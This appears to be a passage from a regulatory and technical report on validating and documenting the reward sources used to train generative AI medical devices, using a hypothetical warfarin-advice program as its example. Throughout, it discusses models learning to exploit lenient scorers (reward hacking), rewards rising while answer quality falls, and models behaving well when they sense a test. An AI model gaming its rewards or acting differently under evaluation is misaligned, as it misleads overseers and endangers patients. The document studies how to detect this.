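An examiner would notice most of these faults without knowing anything about the graph. For example, reading a few answers is enough to discover that the important advice comes last. The fault in the clinical knowledge row is different, because an examiner will find it only if a question happens to cover it.

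The second part is clinical confirmation, meaning tests in real or realistic clinical conditions. The FDA describes five kinds, in rising order of rigour:

- **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on information from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment** runs it alongside current care, with its outputs hidden from the people providing that care.
- **Standardised patient interactions** use trained actors.
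- **Clinician adjudication** has clinicians assess its performance on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether an answer came from the device.
- **Prospective studies** follow new patients, in some cases in a randomised trial.

The agency doesn't expect a prospective study for every device. Shadow deployment seems particularly useful for models trained with rewards, because a model that has learned to behave well in anything resembling a test has fewer signs in a live hospital that it is being evaluated.

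An answer about drug treatment often has no single correct wording, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". For a program that only advises, the fair comparison may be between a doctor using it and a doctor working alone. The paper also includes this option, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm.

### Common faults and rare ones

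Suppose a fault affects a share p of all the cases that doctors bring to the program, and the company draws n test cases at random from the same population. The chance that at least one affected case is in the test is

chance of appearing = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Fault affects | Chance that 1,000 random cases include it | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | More than 99.9% | About 300 |
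| 1 case in 1,000 | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 1 case in 5,000 | 18% | About 15,000 |
| 1 case in 50,000 | 2% | About 150,000 |

Testing is therefore very good at finding common faults. If the program still preferred warfarin to newer drugs for atrial fibrillation, the first few dozen cases would probably show it, since that condition is among the main reasons for taking an anticoagulant. But a missing warning about an uncommon herbal remedy might affect one case in 5,000. A test of 1,000 cases would most likely include no patient who takes the remedy. If doctors used the program for a million cases a year, about 200 would involve it.

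Even 18 percent is optimistic, because it assumes that every affected case produces a failure and that the grader notices it. If the program omits the warning in half of the affected cases, and the grader notices four out of five omissions, the chance of catching the fault in 1,000 cases falls to about 8 percent. Someone must then take the failure seriously, even though one failure in 1,000 leaves a score of 99.9 percent, which would meet almost any acceptance threshold that applies to the average.

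Comparing the program with the median clinician wouldn't necessarily help, because the median clinician may not know about the remedy either, and the program could pass by being no worse. That may be a fair standard for one consultation, but every hospital that buys the program gets the same gap. Doctors' gaps vary, and a colleague or pharmacist may catch what one doctor misses.

The best reply is that test cases don't have to be random. The company could list every known interaction with warfarin and write cases for each, so that an interaction affecting one patient in 5,000 gets as many questions as the one with fluconazole. Any sensible evaluation of a drug-advice program should do this, but it works less well for combinations of three or more drugs. If the program covers 1,500 other drugs, the company can test warfarin with each of them, but there are more than 1.1 million ways to combine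 warfarin with two of them. Eglovitch quotes the FDA as making the general point that, for generative devices, the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

The company also needs a list of known interactions. If it takes the list from the graph that supplied the rewards, any interaction missing from the graph will also be missing from the test. With an independent list, it can compare the list to the graph and add test questions where they disagree, which finds rare faults far more efficiently than drawing cases at random. But a tester who hasn't been told which graph the company trained on can't make that comparison.

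Knowing the source also makes each failure more informative. Suppose the graph contains 100 false entries and the program has learned them all. If each affects one case in 5,000, with no overlap, the program will get 2 percent of cases wrong because of them. A random test of 1,000 cases would include about 20 of these errors, from about 18 different entries, and miss the other 82 or so. If the company corrected only the failures it had seen, most of the problem would remain. Someone who could trace the failures to the graph could look for a common cause, such as a careless batch of updates, and check the entries that the test had missed.

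### When the test shares a source with the reward

A company can get around some of these limits by testing more cases, which language models make affordable. Innolitics suggests that people annotate 1,000 reports to train a judge model, which then marks another 9,000. Going from 1,000 random cases to 10,000 raises the chance that a fault affecting 1 in 5,000 comes up from 18 to 86 percent. The extra cases help only if the judge recognises the fault. The 1,000 human annotations are an unreliable check on whether it does, since they have only an 18 percent chance of including an affected case.

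Testing could easily miss errors the program learned in training, because the test answers may come from the same source as the rewards. Suppose the company writes 1,000 test questions from the drug-interaction graph used for the rewards, and 20 of them depend on false entries. A program that has learned the graph perfectly, mistakes included, scores 100 percent, while one that always gives medically correct advice scores 98 percent. The more dangerous program gets the higher score, and adding more questions from the same graph won't change that. Problems caused by missing entries are harder to notice, because the test contains no questions about them.

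Zeng and colleagues' new patient records were a better check on their graph than questions written from it would have been. Other research projects had more in common between the reward and the test. Kansal and Jha used the same graph for both, Gunjal and colleagues and Lu and colleagues used the same judge model, and Dou and colleagues used a version of the same fact checker. Researchers have good reasons to do this, since they often want to know whether a training method works at all. If a manufacturer submitted the same evidence for a device, it would mainly show that the model had learned what the company rewarded.

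The model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored higher on criteria that resembled its rewards but got much worse at the most important decisions. A manufacturer that tested it only on those criteria would have reported that the model had improved.

The FDA's discussion paper deals with part of this problem. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that a company would fix its test methods, scoring rubrics, adjudicators and pass marks in advance. An adjudicator decides whether an answer is acceptable. According to Innolitics, adjudicators should be independent of both the device company and the model's developer, and the FDA adds that this expectation "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, which sells test systems built around LLM judges, takes the sentence as permission to use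 LLMs as judges. Its reading still seems reasonable, provided that the judge is qualified and someone checks its decisions against human ones.

An adjudicator can be independent of the companies involved and still be the source of the training rewards. The anticoagulant program's maker could rent a judge model from a third company unconnected to it or to the developer of its general model. If it used that judge to score answers in training and again to adjudicate the test, it would meet both conditions that Innolitics reports. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that training favours answers that the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge would tend to pass the same mistakes the program had learned. The FDA could interpret independence more broadly and exclude such a judge, but it would first have to find out which model had produced the rewards.

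Rubrics raise a similar difficulty. Innolitics reports that the FDA would want them grounded in guidelines or validated by experts. That is sensible, but a company that trained its program on a collection of guidelines could write its test rubrics from the same collection. If those guidelines were out of date, the program's outdated advice would be marked correct.

Keeping the questions secret would not solve this. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training text and, Wilson Sonsini reports, asks whether outside organisations could hold test sets that manufacturers never see. Such test sets would stop a program from memorising the answers. But if the outside organisation wrote its questions from the publisher's graph, the secret test would repeat the graph's errors just as a public one would.

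Human graders are safer but not perfectly safe, because a pharmacist who isn't sure about a herbal remedy will look it up, perhaps in the same graph that the company licensed. Two graphs from different publishers may also have copied the same drug label. The most independent evidence comes from patients. Clotting tests that changed sharply after past patients added a drug to their warfarin are evidence that doesn't depend on any database of interactions, although there may be too few patients to learn from if the combination is rare.

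So a regulator that wants to judge only the product still has to ask where the rewards came from, to make sure that the test came from a different source. It needs the names and versions of the source and the scorer, but it doesn't need to inspect the whole training process. The company can supply these details for its own stage of training even if the developer of the general model reveals nothing. Tests of the finished device may be the only evidence about that developer's earlier rewards, which is another reason to choose tests from several unrelated sources.

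From August 2028, a European notified body could make the same request under Article 10 of the AI Act and compare the origins of the training and testing data.

### What commenters told the FDA

The docket for the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments and a wide variety of advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports the grid but wants clearer rules for using it. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because without them two companies could place similar products differently. It also warns that if a small move on the grid brought a large increase in testing, companies would design their products around the boundaries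 instead of the risks. The Chamber doesn't want a device's place on the grid to decide its class or route to market, which the law already determines in other ways.

The FDA is considering whether products for patients carry more risk, since patients are less able to judge an answer. The Chamber disagrees, arguing that the use matters more than the user, so a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is less risky than one that recommends changing a medicine today. It would also consider whether a person reviews the output before a decision is made, and how qualified that person is. This would presumably help the company with the anticoagulant program, because a doctor reads every answer. But a doctor can check a statement on the screen much more easily than notice a missing warning, and missing entries in the graph lead to such omissions.

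Groups representing doctors and hospitals may be unwilling to serve as that safeguard. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is persuasive for rewards, because a hospital can run its own cases through the program but cannot tell whether the company's test questions came from the graph used in training. But developers also have the most to gain from a good result, so the independence of adjudicators matters even if developers carry the responsibility.

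The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather have companies show how well a device performs defined tasks, where it is unreliable and what remains uncertain. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026), a device regulation specialist at a law firm, argues that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially new names for the verification and validation that device companies already do. Companies already derive their pass marks from design inputs, which are written requirements for what the product must do. Lenz points out that the FDA's paper doesn't cover how to write these requirements for a generative device, and thinks that question should have come first.

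Both objections are also reasons to examine training, although neither the Chamber nor Lenz makes that connection. During reinforcement learning, the reward is in effect a requirement, since it defines which answers count as good. If the company's written requirements call for safe advice but its rewards measure agreement with a graph, the two can differ, and a reviewer should want to know where. The company also can't properly describe where its program is unreliable if it has never looked for gaps in the source used to train it.

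Device makers have generally resisted new rules in earlier rounds of this debate. Their lobby group, AdvaMed, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient for generative products, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). MedTech Dive reports that in a separate consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, device companies again preferred the existing framework, while patients asked for stronger reporting once products are on sale.

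The FDA's advisers have come closer to asking how a device is made. At a public meeting on generative AI, RAPS reported, members of an advisory committee listed what they thought an application should contain, including the intended patients, estimates of uncertainty, and a description of the model and how the company developed it. For the anticoagulant program, that description would be incomplete without the graph.

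## How the reward source itself could be validated

Knowing which graph trained the anticoagulant program helps a reviewer choose an independent test, but the graph may still be unreliable. Validating it means showing that it is fit for a stated use, here the narrow one of scoring a model's advice about patients who take anticoagulants. A graph that works well as a reference for pharmacists could fail at this, because a pharmacist who sees an odd entry checks it elsewhere, while a scorer applies the entry thousands of times.

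For that use, the facts in the graph must be true, and they must cover the drugs and patients that doctors will ask about. The scorer must mark answers much as a clinician would. Its marks must also stay reliable while the model is being trained to raise them, which is the hardest of the four requirements to show. It is unclear whether the law already requires companies to validate the scorer, and no regulator has published a procedure for doing it. But companies could borrow methods from statisticians and medical researchers.

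### Auditing the facts

The company draws entries from the graph at random, and two pharmacists check each one separately against drug labels, trials and case reports. They shouldn't rely on another interaction database, because one publisher may have copied the other. A third pharmacist settles disagreements. The company then calculates the share of wrong entries, with an upper limit that allows for luck in the sampling, as in tests for rare device faults. If 1 percent of the graph were wrong, 300 random entries would include at least one error about 95 percent of the time. So if all 300 are correct, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that at most about 1 percent of the graph is wrong. One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and three would raise it to 2.6 percent. A graph with ChronoMedKG's error rate of 7.3 percent would produce about 22 errors in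 a sample of 300.

Pharmacists also miss errors. The company can measure how often by planting 30 false entries in the sample without telling them which. If they catch 24, they are missing a fifth of the errors, and the upper limit on the error rate after a clean audit rises from 1 to 1.25 percent.

Errors in even 1 percent of entries could cause a great deal of harm. Suppose the graph has 40,000 entries, and 400 of them describe interactions that could cause a major bleed or a stroke. An audit of 300 randomly chosen entries would include about three of those. If 40 of the 400 were false and all other entries were correct, the audit would find no errors about 74 percent of the time. If all 400 were false, it would still find none about 5 percent of the time.

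The pharmacists should therefore check all 400 dangerous entries and a random sample of the others. They can also prioritize entries that many practice questions depended on, since an error in an entry that never affected a reward can't have reached the model through the rewards.

However, if the company uses the publisher's severity labels to decide which entries are dangerous, the full check will miss any dangerous interaction that the publisher wrongly labelled as minor. The random sample of the remaining entries gives only a little protection against this.

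Rubrics need an audit too, even when physicians wrote them. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics for use in Japan. More than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for recommending the right first aid. Another rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for advice to stop a medicine. Gunjal and colleagues have used HealthBench rubrics as rewards, so defects like these can end up in training.

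### Comparing coverage with the intended use

To check coverage, the company lists the anticoagulants, other medicines, conditions and patient groups covered by the intended use it has declared to the regulator. It compiles this list from sources other than the graph, such as pharmacy dispensing records. Then it looks up each combination in the graph and reports the share it finds.

The share of medicines the graph covers depends on how the company counts them. Suppose the graph includes 1,350 of the 1,500 medicines on the list, which is 90 percent. If the missing 150 are rarely prescribed, the graph might still cover 99 percent of prescriptions. Both figures are worth reporting, along with the share of potentially fatal interactions that the graph includes. Dispensing records also leave out herbal remedies and most medicines that patients buy without a prescription, so the company needs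 another source for those.

Patient groups are harder to cover than drugs. A triple such as "fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9" has no place for a patient's age or kidney function. The graph could therefore contain every pair of drugs on the list and almost nothing about patients with kidney failure, who need different doses.

An absent entry may mean that the publisher's pharmacists looked for an interaction and found none, or that nobody looked. Only the second is a gap, so the company should ask the publisher which combinations its pharmacists have examined.

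To estimate how much the graph lacks, the company could ask anticoagulation specialists to list dangerous interactions without consulting the graph. If they name 200 and the graph has 180 of them, its estimated coverage is 90 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because the specialists learned from much the same literature as the publisher's pharmacists, and both the list and the graph will omit whatever that literature omits.

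A source can also cover the right subject for the wrong country. Hisada and colleagues marked the same answers with rubrics that a language model had only translated into Japanese and with rubrics that physicians had adapted to Japanese practice. The verdict changed on 17.7 percent of the criteria whose wording differed. Verdicts also changed on 7.3 percent of the unchanged criteria when they were marked a second time, so the scorer's inconsistency explains only part of the difference. One answer about chest pain correctly told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. It scored 0.51 under the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted one.

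The average score of the 18 models tested rose by only 0.027, and their ranking hardly changed. A company that looked only at averages would have concluded that translation was good enough. But one adaptation concerned patients who stop warfarin briefly and need another drug in the meantime. The original rubric specified one type of heparin, and the Japanese version specified another. A Japanese version of the anticoagulant program, if trained on the original rubric, could lose reward for following local practice.

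### Checking the scorer against clinicians

To validate the scorer, clinicians mark a sample of the model's answers without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and the company compares the two sets of verdicts. The percentage that match is a misleading measure. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave when OpenAI checked HealthBench's automated grader. The physicians decided that the answer met the criterion in 77 percent of cases, so a grader that approved everything would have matched 77 percent of their verdicts.

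Researchers often use macro F1 instead, which scores the judge separately on "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two scores. A perfect judge scores 1, and the judge that approves everything scores about 0.44.

Later projects have tested newer judges. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the same HealthBench data to test an open model from Google. Hisada and colleagues compared nine graders with physicians' verdicts on 997 criteria. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 32 models choose the better of two answers to questions about medical images. Guessing would match the clinicians' choices about half the time.

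| Study | Judge | Judge against clinicians | Clinicians against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | About the same |
| *MeditronFO* | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B, the best of nine | 0.851 | 0.756 |
| Ding and colleagues | OpenAI's o1, the best of 32 | 68.9% of choices | No comparable figure |

The table doesn't show that judges mark better than doctors, because Hisada and colleagues compared the judges with verdicts that physicians had settled after a review, whereas the figure of 0.756 compares physicians working alone. Ding and colleagues tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. Their most useful finding may be that medical training alone doesn't make a model a good judge, since models built for medicine matched the clinicians only about 54 to 55 percent of the time.

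Disagreement among clinicians limits what any such check can prove. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5 percent of the cases, mostly borderline ones. This affects rewards because group-relative training often depends on choosing between similar answers. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked necessary information, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. The anticoagulant program's maker could therefore get a clearer result by stating each patient's kidney function and current dose in the validation cases, but the gain would be small because missing information explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

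The direction of a judge's errors matters more than its overall score, because training reinforces answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Several recent judges have been too lenient. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), a judge rated 61 of 88 conversations "Strong", while medically trained annotators settled on that rating for 42. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether four judges could recognise an appropriate expression of uncertainty in 50 answers. GPT-5.5 wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed one, and the other three judges' errors were also mostly lenient.

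Other judges are too strict. The judge in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scored clinical safety almost a point lower on average than clinicians did. Leniency can also vary between judges on the same task. Mahmoud and colleagues found that wrong acceptances made up 4.4 percent of GPT-5's verdicts on medical criteria but 37.1 percent of a smaller open model's. So a company can't rely on a figure published for a different judge or a different kind of question.

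The validation also needs a separate figure for each criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. It recommends validating a judge on each criterion, because a judge that rates completeness accurately may still misjudge safety. For the anticoagulant program, the company would report separate figures for bleeding warnings, doses and follow-up tests. The company should also avoid a judge built on the same general model as the program, since *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) warns that judges may favour their own outputs.

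Measuring wrong acceptances requires many bad answers, which a decent model rarely writes. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), researchers collected 72 answers to cases with missing information or prompts that pressed the model to commit itself, both of which make unsafe answers more likely. They did not use the judge's verdicts to select answers, since doing so would have biased the result. Clinicians considered 9 to 12 percent of the answers unsafe, depending on how many clinicians had to agree. The judge caught seven of eight unsafe answers, but with so few unsafe answers, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 47 percent to nearly 100 percent.

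To show that a scorer wrongly accepts no more than 1 percent of bad answers, the company would need to test it on about 300 bad answers and have it reject every one. If a tenth of the answers it collects are bad, clinicians would have to read about 3,000 to find that many. It would take less work to introduce errors into good answers, for example by changing 2.5 mg of apixaban to 5 mg or "raises" to "lowers". These artificial errors may not resemble the ones a model learns to make during training, so they can supplement real bad answers but not replace them.

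Scorers that match concepts instead of judging whole answers need the same tests. Mu and colleagues counted two phrases as the same if a language program gave them similar enough numerical codes. An answer spoiled by swapping one drug name for a similar one would show whether the threshold separates the two. They also instructed the models that extracted triples from the original explanations to add clinically essential steps that the text had skipped. A scorer that followed the same instructions when reading a trainee model's answer could give credit for a clotting test that the answer never mentioned.

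### Watching the scores during training

A scorer can pass all these tests and still fail in use. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad answers, independently each time. It will almost certainly reject any particular bad answer, but reinforcement learning gives the model many attempts. The chance that the scorer accepts at least one of 64 bad answers is

1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

If the 64 answers form one group and the scorer gives the accepted one a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the group-relative formula gives the accepted answer an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1.7 for a sole winner in a group of four. Training then makes that answer more likely, so the model writes more answers like it, and the scorer will probably accept some of those for the same reason. The 1 percent figure no longer applies because it described the answers the model wrote before training.

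A real scorer's mistakes aren't independent, which can make matters better or worse. If the scorer accepts a bad answer only when it contains a certain phrase, the model may write thousands of answers without using that phrase. Once the model does use it, the scorer will accept every bad answer that contains it.

A scorer must be much more accurate to supply rewards than to mark a test. To keep the chance of accepting a bad answer in 64 attempts below 5 percent, it could wrongly accept only about 1 bad answer in 1,250. Showing this would require testing it on roughly 3,700 bad answers and finding that it rejected them all. Innolitics has proposed that engineers and radiologists audit a judge used for device testing, with a requirement that they agree with more than 95 percent of its verdicts. That may be reasonable when the judge marks each answer once. But if a judge wrongly accepted 5 percent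 of bad answers, it would have a 96 percent chance of accepting at least one in 64 bad attempts.

Few companies could reach that standard in advance, so they have to look for problems during training, though some weaknesses are visible even before it starts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that adding an unnecessary high-risk test to an answer changed a weighted-sum reward by only 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. When the researchers grouped the criteria and added conditions that cancelled a group's credit, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points. The maker of the anticoagulant program could make similar edits to a few hundred answers, such as deleting the bleeding warning, and correct the formula if the reward barely changes. *MetaRubric* reports better results on medical tasks from a related change, in which the scorer explicitly checks that the required information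 is present.

During training, the company can save copies of the model at regular intervals and test each one on the same questions, which are kept out of training. Both the training scorer and a second scorer mark the answers. If only the training scorer's marks keep rising, the model is probably learning to exploit that scorer. Mahmoud and colleagues did this every 25 training steps with 300 questions. With their weaker judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, although the reference judges' marks had peaked midway. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training scorer passed answers that an outside judge failed. This happened on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training and on nearly half afterwards.

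If the second scorer is a different judge that uses the same graph, it can reveal matching errors but not false entries in the graph. The anticoagulant program's maker would so also need a second source, such as a set of interactions that its own pharmacists have verified. Different judges can also share a tendency to be lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* found that combining four judges did not generally improve agreement with clinicians. Requiring all four to approve an answer roughly halved the number of wrong acceptances, but eight or nine remained among the 50 answers.

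Clinicians should therefore mark some of the answers too. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes the choice between benchmarks, human evaluation and evaluation by models as a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale. A mixture suits this case, with the second scorer marking every answer and pharmacists marking a selection. At five points during training, pharmacists could mark the 100 answers whose rewards had risen the most, without knowing how far training had gone. Finding no errors in 100 answers would show only that fewer than about 3 percent of such answers were wrong, but a sudden cluster of errors would be obvious. The company must not use the pharmacists' marks as rewards or restart training until the marks look good, because the model would then gradually learn to satisfy the pharmacists too.

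Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a check that needs no second judge. The model writes some answers while seeing the rubric, and software compares how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In four training runs, correlations between this measure and the reference judges' marks ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Any company could afford to use the check, but it takes the rubric as its standard and so can't show whether the rubric is wrong.

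### Precedents for validating a tool

Through its voluntary Medical Device Development Tools programme, the FDA evaluates some of the tools that companies use to develop and test devices. The agency can qualify a tool for a particular context of use, and any company may then rely on it in that context without proving its suitability again. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA's August 2026 paper mentions this programme as a possible model for having outside organisations develop tools to evaluate generative devices.

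A similar scheme could suit the publisher of the drug-interaction graph. The publisher would submit the graph once, for scoring advice about anticoagulants in adults, and every company that licensed it would benefit. However, the programme is mainly for tools that measure something about a device or a patient, whereas a reward source shapes the device. The publisher also replaces the graph every quarter, so the FDA would have to decide whether qualifying one release would cover the next. Each device company would still have to validate its own scorer and reward formula.

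The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug decisions offers a way to decide how much validation is enough. It covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company first defines the question and the AI's context of use. It then assesses the risk, based on how much the decision depends on the AI compared with other evidence and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company plans its checks according to that risk, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the AI is credible enough for that use. Covington considers the risk grid in the August 2026 paper similar in concept, so the approach should be somewhat familiar to the FDA's device reviewers.

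The anticoagulant program's scorer would be high risk on both counts, because no clinician marked the answers and a mistake could lead to a fatal bleed. If pharmacists had also marked a tenth of the answers, training would have depended less on the scorer and the company could justify checking it less thoroughly. The guidance doesn't apply to devices, though, and it leaves the thresholds to discussion between the company and the agency.

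Aviation has a more definite rule. DO-178C, the standard that aviation authorities accept for aircraft software, requires developers to qualify any tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required process if nobody verifies the tool's output. The requirements are strictest for tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, since they can introduce errors, and lighter for tools that can only fail to detect errors. A scorer used in training belongs closer to the first group, because its rewards determine how the program's weights change.

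The rule also supports the companies' side, but only to the extent that device tests would expose a bad reward. Developers of aircraft software often don't qualify their compilers, the tools that turn written code into a working program, because they test the compiled program thoroughly. A device company could argue that it needn't qualify the scorer because it also tests the finished program. But aircraft developers must test every written requirement, and for the most critical software they must also show that each condition in the code can affect the outcome. Nobody can test a language model that completely. The aviation exemption also offers no support to a company that uses the same scorer to mark its device tests.

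### Whether device testing is a better use of the money

Pharmacists who audit a graph could instead spend those hours marking the finished program's answers. If each check takes ten minutes, two pharmacists who both review the 400 dangerous entries and 300 others would need about 233 hours in total, enough to mark 1,400 answers. The company could ask three questions about each of the 400 dangerous interactions and have time left over. This would test the product itself, including its prompt and interface, and the pharmacists would not spend time on false entries that never changed the model.

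For known dangers, then, the case for testing the device is stronger than the case for auditing the graph. But pharmacists can't grade an answer about an interaction without knowing the correct answer, and establishing that is most of the work of auditing the graph's entry. Once pharmacists have verified the 400 interactions, the company can use the results as the answer key for its device tests and check the graph against them with very little extra work, so it has much less need to choose between the two.

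Auditing early has other advantages. An error in the graph takes a few minutes to correct before training, but afterwards the company may have to retrain the model. One audit can also serve every company that licenses the graph, though each still has to test its own device. Checks during training can also improve the product, because a company that sees the second scorer's marks peak can stop training before the model gets worse.

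Language models can reduce the work required for an audit. For *JHealthBench-L*, a model drafted the changes to about 1,000 criteria and cited its sources, and five specialists decided what to keep. They rewrote only 4.4 percent of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians, who didn't know which text the model had written, then approved 93.6 percent without changes. However, the model tended to add conditions, and physicians had to remove unsuitable criteria and correct the weights. A language model could gather the evidence for each entry in a drug graph, as long as pharmacists make the decisions, some of them without seeing the model's suggestions.

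Some companies would gain little from auditing their rewards. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to Lung-R1's diagnoses, so its developers would have done better to check the worked examples. Syed's grid experiments suggest a way to test how much a graph matters. When Syed scrambled the graph's links while keeping their number the same, its benefit largely disappeared. A device company could do a small training run with a scrambled graph. If the model performed as well as one trained with the real graph, the facts in the graph had probably contributed little.

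None of these studies compared the safety gained from an hour of auditing with an hour of device testing, so any order of priority is a judgement. The anticoagulant program's maker should probably begin by verifying the 400 dangerous interactions, because that helps with both auditing and device testing. The checks during training come next, since the scorer worked without supervision. The random audit of the remaining entries can come last if pharmacists compiled the graph. If language models extracted it, there is no good reason to assume a low error rate, and the company should do the random audit before any training.

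## What manufacturers must document about training rewards

An audit of the drug-interaction graph is of little use to a reviewer unless the company can show that its pharmacists checked the release that supplied the rewards. The publisher replaces the graph every quarter, so a company that didn't record the release number may later have to guess which one it used. Reward provenance is the record of which source, version and scorer produced the rewards used to train a model. No American or European rule requires this record by name, though several require parts of it.

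### What a complete record would hold

An inspector could test such a record by scoring an old answer again and checking that the number is the same. The answer with eight claims earned a graph reward of 0.75. To repeat that calculation, the inspector needs the same release of the graph, the language model that split the answer into claims, the rule for matching claims to triples, and the rule that a partly supported claim earns half a mark. If the company had kept everything except the half-mark rule, the inspector would know only that the reward was between 0.625 and 0.875.

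For the anticoagulant program, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Developer, exact version, date of download |
| Source and release | Publisher, product name, January 2026 release, hash of the file |
| Method of compiling facts | Pharmacists wrote each entry from drug labels and trials; a second pharmacist checked it |
| Practice questions | 20,000 cases that a named language model wrote from paths in the graph, with its prompt |
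| Scorer | Version, prompt and settings of the model that splits answers into claims; the matching code |
| Reward formula | Half a mark for partial support; the weight of each part of the reward; any penalties |
| Gaps and error rates | Few herbal remedies; one error in a random audit of 300 entries; the scorer accepted 4 of 300 bad answers |
| Training log | Run 7 used all of the above, and its last saved copy became the product |
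| Answers and scores | Every answer the model wrote in training, with its reward |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one entry in the graph would change the hash, so an inspector can check that a file is the one the company used.

The record includes error rates because a score can be reproduced exactly and still be wrong. It also includes the saved answers, so that anyone who finds a false entry in the knowledge source can look up which answers it affected.

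Some training designs require additional records. Baichuan changed its rubric criteria during training and reused stored verdicts for about 80 percent of claims. A manufacturer using the same method would have to keep the stored verdicts and record when it added or dropped each criterion. If another company hosts the judge model, it may withdraw the version used in training. Nobody could then repeat the scoring, and the saved verdicts would be the only remaining evidence of what the judge did.

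The log should also include a line for each abandoned run. Engineers often try several reward formulas and keep the one that works best, as Kansal and Jha did. This is good practice if they compare the formulas on questions kept separate from the final test. If they compared ten formulas on the final test itself and submitted the best result, the score would overstate the model's performance, and a reviewer might only find out from the log of abandoned runs.

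### What the rules ask for now

The next table compares these items with three texts: the section on model description and development in the FDA's 2025 draft guidance, Annex II of the MDR, and Annex IV of the AI Act. The two annexes list what a manufacturer's technical documentation must contain. An item is marked "required" if the text plainly covers it and "arguable" if a reviewer could reasonably read the text as covering it. The FDA's draft only makes recommendations, so its strongest mark is "asked for".

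| Item | FDA draft, section IX | MDR, Annex II | AI Act, Annex IV (for devices, from August 2028) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Asked for, with its pre-training data | Arguable | Required: outside pre-trained systems and how the provider changed them |
| Source and release | Arguable: needed for "an equivalent model" | Arguable: part of the design stages | Required if rewards are training data: provenance |
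| Method of compiling facts | Absent | Absent | Arguable: how the provider obtained the data |
| Practice questions | Arguable: needed for "an equivalent model" | Arguable: part of the design stages | Required: they are training data |
| Scorer | Arguable: needed for "an equivalent model" | Arguable: part of the design stages | Required in outline, as a labelling procedure; version and prompt arguable |
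| Reward formula | Arguable: "loss function(s)" | Arguable: part of the design stages | Required: what the system is designed to optimise for |
| Gaps and error rates | Absent | Arguable: a known risk | Arguable: the data's scope and characteristics |
| Training log | Arguable: settings asked for, but not the release behind each run | Absent | Arguable: steps of development |
| Answers and scores | Absent | Absent | Absent |

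Most of the FDA column depends on the agency's request for a description of the algorithms and models "sufficiently detailed to enable a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model". A practitioner who knew only that the company had used reinforcement learning and a drug graph couldn't do that, given how much the reward formula mattered in Kansal and Jha's experiments. On a fair reading, the company should therefore describe the graph release, the scorer and the formula. The request doesn't cover errors in the graph, because a practitioner could produce an equivalent model without knowing about them.

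The more detailed items in that section suit older kinds of AI. The section lists supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised, federated and active learning as examples of training methods, but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. The FDA also asks about loss functions, the quantities that training software tries to make as small as possible. In group-relative training, the loss depends on the rewards, so a full explanation of it would include the reward formula. But a company could appear to answer the question by writing "group relative policy optimization" and adding a few settings.

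The agency also suggests submitting convergence curves, which show the loss leveling off during training. The nearest equivalent for the anticoagulant program is a graph of the average reward. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the reward can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, so this graph could mislead a reviewer. The company should plot a second scorer's marks on the same graph.

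The draft guidance includes an example of a model card, a short summary of a model and its performance. A card could give the graph's name and release date, so a hospital pharmacist could see how old the program's knowledge is. A card has little room for prompts or training logs, so it can't replace the full record.

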